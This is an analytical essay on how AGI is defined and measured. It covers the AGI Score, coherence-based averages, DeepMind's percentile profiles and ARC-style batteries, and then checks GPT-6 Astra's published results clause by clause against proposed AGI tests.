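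*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) turned CHC into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the work on MMLU. His 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed CHC, and Gary Marcus, who made the ten-task bet with Brundage.

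"A Definition of AGI" derives ten abilities from the broad level of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence, divides each into narrower ones, and describes tests for those. Each of the ten is worth 10% of an AGI Score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other tests, but the paper gives it no extra weight because the same may not be true of machines.

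| Ability | Some of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
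| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a set of instructions days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising and making images, rotating shapes | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
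| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as a text-only model. It also scored zero for reasoning, but in that case it failed the tests.

In one reasoning item, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps are mouldy, and the question is whether she is likely to know this. The answer is no, because she can't see into the can. A system that answers yes has failed to separate the information it was given from what Mary knows. GPT-5 got full marks for this kind of question.

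In a typical memory item, the system reads a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it has to answer questions in a new session about the plot and the characters' motives. Other items test whether it remembers which name goes with which face, or still follows a user's instruction about commas a week later. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI.

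The marking is fairly crude. In visual perception, for example, a system gets 2% if it is proficient at one of five tasks and 4% if it is proficient at all five, so a system that can do four scores the same as a system that can do one. Some thresholds are based on existing benchmarks. A score of 85% on WinoGrande, for instance, "strongly suggests proficiency" at understanding single sentences.

The AGI Score has no official question set. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and testers can replace a benchmark that is no longer useful. But two testers may give the same system different totals, and readers then have to decide whose marking is more reasonable, which is the kind of argument an operational definition is supposed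 to avoid.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The tests leave out touch and physical skill, use only English, and sample only some areas of knowledge. Weighting the ten scores equally is one choice among many. The total could also be misleading, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

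In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from the summer of 2025, so its score of 57% is out of date as a measure of current AI.

### What one zero does to an average

The AGI Score is compensatory below 100%. For example, GPT-5's full marks for mathematics make up for some of what it lost on memory. But a system can reach 100% only with full marks in everything, so as a definition of AGI, the score is an all-must-pass rule like those of the Metaculus batteries. The choice of average affects only how far from AGI a system appears to be.

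The choice of average greatly affects GPT-5's overall score. With each ability scored out of 100 instead of 10, its scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 570 ÷ 10, or 57. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because the score for long-term storage is zero. By this measure GPT-5 has made no progress toward AGI, and the result would be the same if it had full marks for the other nine abilities.

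Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every important area, since a complex system can do no more than its weakest part allows. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati declines to pick a single value of p. He calculates the average for every value between −1 and 1 and takes the mean of the results:

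AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". A system whose scores are all equal gets the same result for every p, while a system with uneven scores gets lower results as p decreases. The table gives his results, which start from a total of 58% for GPT-5, although the original scores add up to 57%.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
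| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| AGI_AUC | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's exact geometric mean is zero, because its long-term storage score is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and 16% is the result if that number is one-millionth of full marks. The mean depends heavily on this floor. With the original scores, a floor of one-millionth gives 15%, one-hundredth gives 39%, and one-trillionth gives 4%. The combined measure is much less sensitive to the floor, and a true zero would lower GPT-5's result only from 24% to about 22%.

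The combined measure, however, is very sensitive to a small improvement in the weakest ability. If a new version of GPT-5 earned one of the ten marks for long-term storage by remembering its users' preferences between sessions, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 58%, but its coherence score would roughly double, to about 48%. Fourati regards such large gains as a sign that the measure rewards balance. That describes the mathematics fairly, but remembering users' preferences hardly seems enough to take a system from a quarter of the way to AGI to nearly half.

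Strict averages also depend on how many abilities the tester divides the mind into. The AGI Score treats working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval as three abilities, in which GPT-5 gets 8 marks out of 30. If they were a single ability called memory, GPT-5 would score 27% on it and have no zeros. Its geometric mean over the resulting eight abilities would then be 58% instead of zero. The arithmetic mean would rise too, but only from 57% to 65%.

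Finer divisions have the opposite effect, lowering the score. When Fourati also calculates geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's score for reasoning falls from 70% to 19% because it has a zero for adaptation. Testers measure adaptation with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, and it is worth one mark in a hundred in the AGI Score. A tester who wanted a low score for any system or person could probably get one by dividing abilities finely enough to find a zero.

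Fourati compares his measure with other tests. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 18% for the Pro version and about 10% for another setting. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks. These comparisons are weak support for the measure, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and there's no reason they should match. With only two models and a wide choice of benchmarks, it would also be easy to find a close match by chance.

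### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

An average score is more informative about a person than about a machine, because human abilities tend to be correlated and a machine's may not be. Two adults with the same overall score on an intelligence test may have different strengths, but it would be surprising if one were excellent at mathematics and remembered nothing from the day before. GPT-5 has roughly this combination of strength and weakness.

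Whether a high score in one ability should make up for a low score in another also depends on the work. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of success at anything that requires reading and a 50% chance at anything that requires memory. Another always succeeds at reading and always fails at memory. If half the tasks in a job require only reading and the other half only memory, both systems will complete about half of them, which matches the arithmetic mean of their scores. If every task requires both abilities, and failures of one are independent of failures of the other, the first system will succeed 25% of the time and the second never will, so multiplying the scores is more accurate than averaging them.

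Most real jobs include some tasks that need long-term memory and some that don't. An assistant without long-term memory can translate a letter as well as any other, but it can't manage a six-month project if it forgets each day's work by the next morning.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. A model that can't store new memories may reread a huge record of past events, and a model that misremembers facts may search the web. They argue that such methods take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. So they turn off search when testing whether a model invents facts, and turn off outside tools in all the storage tests.

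This is reasonable for finding out what is wrong with a model, but less so for deciding whether it is an AGI. People also rely on notebooks and libraries, and a lawyer who looks up a case is not considered less competent for it. If a workaround fails on long tasks, testers can show this by setting long tasks. If it doesn't fail, it is unclear why the system should lose marks for using it.

The strictest rules also misclassify some people. A deaf person would score zero on most of the auditory tests, and a person with severe amnesia would score zero on long-term storage, so their geometric means would be zero or close to it. The amnesia would be a serious disability, but neither person would lack general intelligence. Fourati argues that a system that fails completely at perception or long-term memory can't be general, whatever its average. That can't be part of what "general intelligence"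 means when we apply the words to people, though it may be a sensible requirement for machines that have to work without help.

An arithmetic total is probably best for measuring progress, since it rises with each improvement and doesn't jump when a score goes from zero to one. But the individual scores matter more than any average for deciding whether a system qualifies as an AGI.

### DeepMind's percentiles

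In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties and report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile, such as the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 40th for attention, with no total score.

Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be wrong. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several building blocks at once.

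The list overlaps with the one by Hendrycks and colleagues but draws on a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Unlike theirs, it doesn't include mathematics or general knowledge as separate abilities. It also omits speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every task. They prefer to test whole systems, with any built-in tools, so testers must make sure that a test of memory for historical events doesn't become a test of web search.

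The 2026 framework's forerunner was *Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It replaced a single threshold with a series of stages and rated systems on how capable and how general they were. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks. The thresholds for "expert" and "virtuoso" were the 90th and 99th percentiles. *Levels of AGI* left the choice of tests for later, and the 2026 framework is meant to fill that gap.

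Burnell and colleagues say that good tests exist for perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but large gaps remain in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so AI systems may have seen them in training. The three profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much a weakness in one faculty would matter in practice.

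Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of executive functions and of the four faculties with gaps. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

Some tests now exist as a result. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, one of the winners of the executive-functions prize. It consists of simple strategy games whose goals or rules change partway through. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. A version of Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a "critical mistake", wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

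That is a vivid example of poor planning, but Turn Bench falls far short of what the framework requires. Its human baseline is five people, who found the games easy, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education. zxsimon also admits that nobody knows whether success at the games carries over to real work, and that a model might do better with a different prompt. A contest can supply separate tests like this one, but somebody has to combine them, keep the questions private and give them all to the same people. A complete battery for the ten faculties does not seem to exist yet.

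### Which humans, and how many of them

Even with a complete battery, whether a system counts as AGI would depend on the human standard chosen. The table compares an invented system profile with three possible standards. The 80th percentile represents a well-educated adult.

| Faculty | System's percentile | Above the median? | At least 80th? | At least 99th? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55 | Yes | No | No |
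| Generation | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Learning | 52 | Yes | No | No |
| Memory | 85 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metacognition | 58 | Yes | No | No |
| Executive functions | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| Problem solving | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social cognition | 82 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standards met | | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Someone who uses the median as the standard could call this system an AGI, while someone who uses the 99th percentile could say it isn't close, even though they agree about every measurement. Burnell and colleagues don't say which standard makes a system an AGI. They say a system above the median on everything would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on everything could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

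The 80th percentile is only a rough stand-in for "a well-educated adult", because that phrase means different things in different parts of the AGI Score. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. For full marks in science, it needs the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for university credit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this grade often puts a student in about the top fifth of candidates. The test of finding rules uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker completes a pattern of shapes. A system gets half marks at the 50th percentile and full marks at the 90th. Full marks in algebra require solving competition problems, and full marks in calculus require working with functions of several variables, which most graduates have never studied or have forgotten.

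Few people would get 100% on all these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a full score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in them, and that a college degree is not enough to get one. They don't give a total for any actual person, so it is hard to know how rare such people are. GPT-5's 57% would mean something quite different if a typical graduate scored 95% rather than 75%.

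A percentile also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and graduates in the sample average 110. A system that scores 110 is at the median for graduates but at the 75th percentile for the whole sample. *Levels of AGI* compares systems with adults who are skilled at the task, which can be far more demanding than comparing them with all adults. A system that can't translate Portuguese at all matches the median adult but falls well below the median adult with that skill.

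Being above the median on every faculty is a higher standard than it seems. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Real abilities are correlated, so suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, like the verbal and spatial abilities in the earlier example. Each score, measured from the median, is then the sum of a part that all ten faculties share and an equally variable, independent part of its own. A person is above the median on all ten only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is lower than each of the ten separate parts. Each of these 11 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is one in 11, or about 9%.

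On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, and a typical person's weakest faculty would be at about the 14th percentile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. They may well be right, but about nine-tenths of the people in the sample also fall below the median on at least one faculty. A machine that beat the median person on every faculty would therefore be more consistently able than most of the people who took the tests. To be as even across faculties as a typical person, it would only need to avoid very low scores.

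## The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two prominent executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Neither named a test for AGI, but other people have proposed many, including the two Metaculus batteries and the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Astra can be checked against these clause by clause.

### What Brockman and Huang said

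Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the spring he had said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. OpenAI's launch materials, however, make no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

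On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an earlier post, which he deleted, had said 300,000. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas (The Next Web, 2026). Both men profit when people believe that large data centres produce AGI. The claim could still be true, but Huang offered no evidence for it beyond the number of chips.

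Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang had also said in March that AGI had already been achieved. His standard then was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If he still held to that standard in September, then by his account AGI had been achieved months before Astra.

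### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs an AGI research conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed.

The list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI and the Marcus-Brundage tasks. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine, and the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts to computer-generated environments. Other entries concern Atari games, robots, automated laboratories and self-driving cars.

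The comparison reported in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* separates four kinds of evidence: direct results for Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable test. The evidence for both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The society concludes that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is an AGI.

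Astra has many direct results, but few come from tests that anyone proposed as a definition of AGI. For example, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a definition, but ARC Prize does not treat success on it as proof of AGI.

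### Three definitions, clause by clause

The table applies the two Metaculus definitions and the tasks Marcus and Brundage agreed on for their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* "Not tested" means no result for Astra seems to have been published. "Another system only" means a different system has passed the test or a similar one. Two entries rely on Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, which collects OpenAI's results and outside reactions to them.

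| Definition | Clause | Status for Astra | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Loebner-style Turing test | Another system only | GPT-4.5 beat real people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats |
| Aguirre | 90% on Winograd schemas | Another system only | UNICORN scored 91.2% on WinoGrande |
| Aguirre | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Another system only | OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 |
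| Aguirre | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Not tested | Outsiders cannot inspect the data |
| Aguirre | All of *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours | Not tested | Random network distillation took about 9,100 hours |
| Barnett | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not tested | Jones and Bergen left longer tests for later |
| Barnett | Assembling a model Ferrari | Not tested | No public demonstration seems to exist for any system |
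| Barnett | 90% average on MMLU | Another system only | OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4.1 |
| Barnett | 90% on interview-level APPS problems | Not tested | GPT-4 solved 55.0% with repeated revision |
| Aguirre and Barnett | One system that can explain its work | Not tested | Astra kept notes on its play in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize |
| Marcus-Brundage | Follow a new film | Not tested | None |
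| Marcus-Brundage | Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Not tested | None |
| Marcus-Brundage | Write short biographies without inventing facts | Not tested | OpenAI's own tests still found some invented facts, according to Live Science |
| Marcus-Brundage | Learn almost any new video game | Partly shown | ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and abstract |
| Marcus-Brundage | Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Not tested | Praise from a legal software company, quoted by Live Science |
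| Marcus-Brundage | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not tested | None at that length |
| Marcus-Brundage | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not tested | None |
| Marcus-Brundage | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not tested | None |
| Marcus-Brundage | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Claimed for another system | An unreleased OpenAI model's proposed proof, described by the AGI Society |
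| Marcus-Brundage | Turn any published proof into a form that software can check | Partly shown | Astra did this for one proof, according to OpenAI |

Astra has no clear pass and no recorded failure on any of the 20 clauses, in most cases because nobody has published a test.

Some of the missing results are easy to guess. Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so it would almost certainly score 600 in SAT mathematics, and it would very likely do at least as well on MMLU as GPT-4.1 did. Its performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* and in a two-hour interrogation by experts is much harder to predict.

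Marcus judged Astra by his own ten tasks. On launch day, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The most likely are the video game and the proofs, the two the table marks as partly shown. If Astra met both, it would still need six more to reach eight.

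### The model Ferrari

Astra's published results are probably least informative about the Ferrari clause. OpenAI's announcement covers computer use, web browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and office work, all of which Astra does through software. The closest result is 95.9% on BenchCAD, where a model writes code that reproduces the shape of a three-dimensional object. This requires some understanding of how parts fit together, but it doesn't test whether the model can pick up a small screw or notice that it has dropped one.

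Barnett's wording allows a tester to supply suitable robotic hardware, so Astra's lack of a body doesn't disqualify it. A tester could connect it to a pair of robot arms and give it the assembly guide. But language models are too slow to adjust a grip many times a second, so a separate, faster program would probably have to control the arms while Astra planned the steps. The judges would then have to decide whether Astra and the control program count as a single system or as the kind of bundle the unified-system clause excludes.

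The AGI Society's list of robotics research includes Open X-Embodiment, a project that pooled training data from many kinds of robot, and the RT-X models trained on that data. These could help someone build the control program, but they wouldn't be evidence that Astra could assemble the car, because Astra is not one of those models.

### Why results from several models don't add up

The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's most striking claim that month, a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, announced within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. The problem is an open question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI credited the proof to an unreleased internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra afterward to formalise and verify it, though many readers would naturally have counted the result as further evidence for Astra.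 When the AGI Society published its comparison, the proof had not yet been independently checked.

Formalising a long proof is difficult, and Astra deserves credit for it if the result holds up, but finding the proof is a different achievement. The AGI Society notes more generally that capabilities demonstrated across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

Suppose one model can do four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks and another can do a different four. Their maker could truthfully say that its AI does eight of the ten, although neither model does more than four. Combining Astra's mathematics with the driving of Waymo's robot taxis would likewise describe a system that doesn't exist. If OpenAI sold its two models as a single product, a tester could fairly judge that product, but would have to run all the other tests on it too.

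The wording of the bet doesn't settle whether one system must perform all eight tasks. Brundage wins if "there exist AI systems" that can perform eight of the tasks, and a panel of judges could read the plural as allowing a different system for each task. Brundage could then win even if no single system had come close to eight. *2025 in AI predictions* records a stricter standard from Marcus, who forecast that no *single* system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

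Results from earlier versions of a model are better evidence of how it would perform than results from unrelated systems, since a new version usually keeps most of the old one's abilities, though not always all of them. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python, and reasoning over long documents. If an older GPT model passed a test, Astra is more likely to pass it too, but Astra itself still has to be tested. This is especially true of the Turing test, because GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on one prompt.

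Even Astra's own results may not all describe the same version. Diario TI notes OpenAI's warning that its scores come from research settings or its developer interface and may differ from what ChatGPT users see. OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks, but the version it released to the public refuses some of that work. Anyone applying a unified-system clause should require the same model, tools and restrictions for every test.

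### Disputes that more testing could settle

People who disagree about whether Astra is an AGI are partly disagreeing about its scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several published results after the launch and was still changing others a day later. For example, it changed the hallucination rate, which measures how often the model invents facts, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different prompts or settings and publishing the best score.

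The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch to 99.9% in the public version, according to Live Science. This 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the two harnesses.

Astra looks weaker in outside tests than in OpenAI's own. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. That was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and worse than Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra had fallen in the rankings on GDPval-AA, which uses tasks from 44 occupations.

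That last result bears directly on the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's own figures don't show that Astra does so either. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model must complete a business process with several steps. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell from these percentages whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for its predecessor. This shows progress between models, whereas the charter's definition compares a system with humans.

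Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He is probably right, given how uneven language models have been so far. Walsh understands AGI as matching all human cognitive abilities, so such a failure would mean that Astra is not AGI by his definition. It would matter much less under a definition that requires only most of those abilities.

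### Disputes about the definition

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same scores. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first language models that could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate, so a system can be general and still not very good. On this view, Astra is an improved AGI and did not cross a threshold to AGI in September.

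Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion by a standard close to Chollet's. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas current models need a large part of the internet. Astra's low move count in ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't change his mind, because the test measures only what happens during the game, not the training.

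Goertzel has used Astra and says that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Comparing Astra with himself sets a higher standard than some of the test batteries do. Most adults can't do everything that an experienced AI researcher can, so a system that came close to Goertzel across a wide range of work would easily beat the human baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose.

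The original meaning of "AGI" doesn't settle the matter, because the term has more than one origin. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to an earlier claim of AGI in *Nature*, argues that the term originally stood for robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who equate it with benchmark scores have weakened it. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing human minds in industry and war. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that the physicist who invented the term, evidently Gubrud, had recently said that AGI was already here.

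Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim for a different reason. She told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against, and she objects to the one in OpenAI's charter because deciding which work is economically valuable is a value judgment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Johnson's criticism applies well to the term "AGI" on its own, but less well to Aguirre's question or the Marcus-Brundage list, which are specific enough to judge Astra against even if many people would dispute that they test for AGI.

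*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, makes the most detailed case for accepting the claim. Analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri judge Astra by its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. They classify it as an early form of "competent" AGI that still needs close supervision, and they admit that it collaborates unreliably. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* uses "competent" for systems that match the median skilled adult, so a reader who knows that scale could easily think Forrester is making a stronger claim than it is.

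Forrester also criticises Marcus, who had dismissed Huang's post as having "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write one definition, the AGI Score, but judged Astra by the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair for the prize-level tasks, but Astra may not meet the AGI Score either. Forrester's analysts saw Astra learn only within a single session, and the AGI Score gives a tenth of its marks for remembering things in later sessions. If that limit is real, Astra can't score 100%, however well it does on the other nine abilities. Marcus and Forrester could still disagree about whether an AGI needs a better memory than Astra's, even if they agreed about what Astra can remember.

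## Whether passing a battery shows general intelligence

People could agree about every one of Astra's scores and still disagree about what a pass would prove. Suppose that one system passed every test in a broad battery. Anyone who concludes that it is generally intelligent needs an argument like this:

1. The tests sample the whole range of human cognition.
2. In people, success on these tests indicates general ability.
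3. Success indicates the same thing in machines.
4. The system did not get its score by preparing for these particular tests.
5. So the system is generally intelligent.

The argument that passing a battery shows general intelligence depends largely on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers claim. A test can be valid for people but not for machines, or the reverse, so each case needs separate evidence.

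### What the tests leave out

Suppose a system lacks a tenth of human mental abilities. A battery of ten tests, each of a randomly chosen ability, would miss every gap 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 44 tests, that falls to about 1%. But designers don't choose tests at random. They prefer tasks that take minutes or hours, happen on a screen and are easy to mark. If a system's gaps all lie outside that group, more tests of the same kind won't find them.

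Learning over months is the most obvious omission. A new employee gradually works out which colleagues to ask, which customers always pay late and which rules nobody follows. The memory items in the AGI Score cover days or a week. A six-month test would cost far more, and the developer might replace the model before it ended.

Whether AGI needs long-term learning depends on the definition. A person with severe amnesia still has general intelligence, but she couldn't train as a nurse. Passing a battery that doesn't test long-term learning could therefore support the claim that a system has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but not the claim that it can do most human jobs.

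Most batteries also leave out physical action. Rohrer argues against neglecting it in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, because the abilities all mammals use to find food and avoid threats came before mathematics and language. That may be good advice for building an intelligent machine, but it doesn't show that a finished one needs a body.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current AI already has general intelligence, and they deny that general intelligence requires a body. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, gives their example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew several objections from readers. One of them,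 Daniel Story, pointed out that the *Nature* article defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so it is odd to call the demand for motor control a bias toward humans.

Hawking's case shows that people can keep their general intelligence after losing most of their movement. But he grew up able to walk, so his case doesn't show that a system could learn everything he knew about the physical world without ever having moved. Language models are better evidence on whether that is possible.

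Tests also set the system's task, so they rarely measure whether it can choose its own goals. Another Daily Nous reader, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when people asked for them. An oracle that could answer any question would be extraordinary, but other people would still have to choose the questions. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by making the player discover each game's goal, but the designers still chose that goal.

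### Why people's scores go together

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and he proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in a set of human test scores. This factor also predicts education, job performance and health, so people's scores indicate more than how well they do on the tests.

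Psychologists disagree about why scores on different mental tests are correlated. Spearman thought the cause was a general mental energy, and others have suggested processing speed or a particular network in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any single ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, even though no process is general. A more recent theory is that growth in one ability leads to growth in others. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

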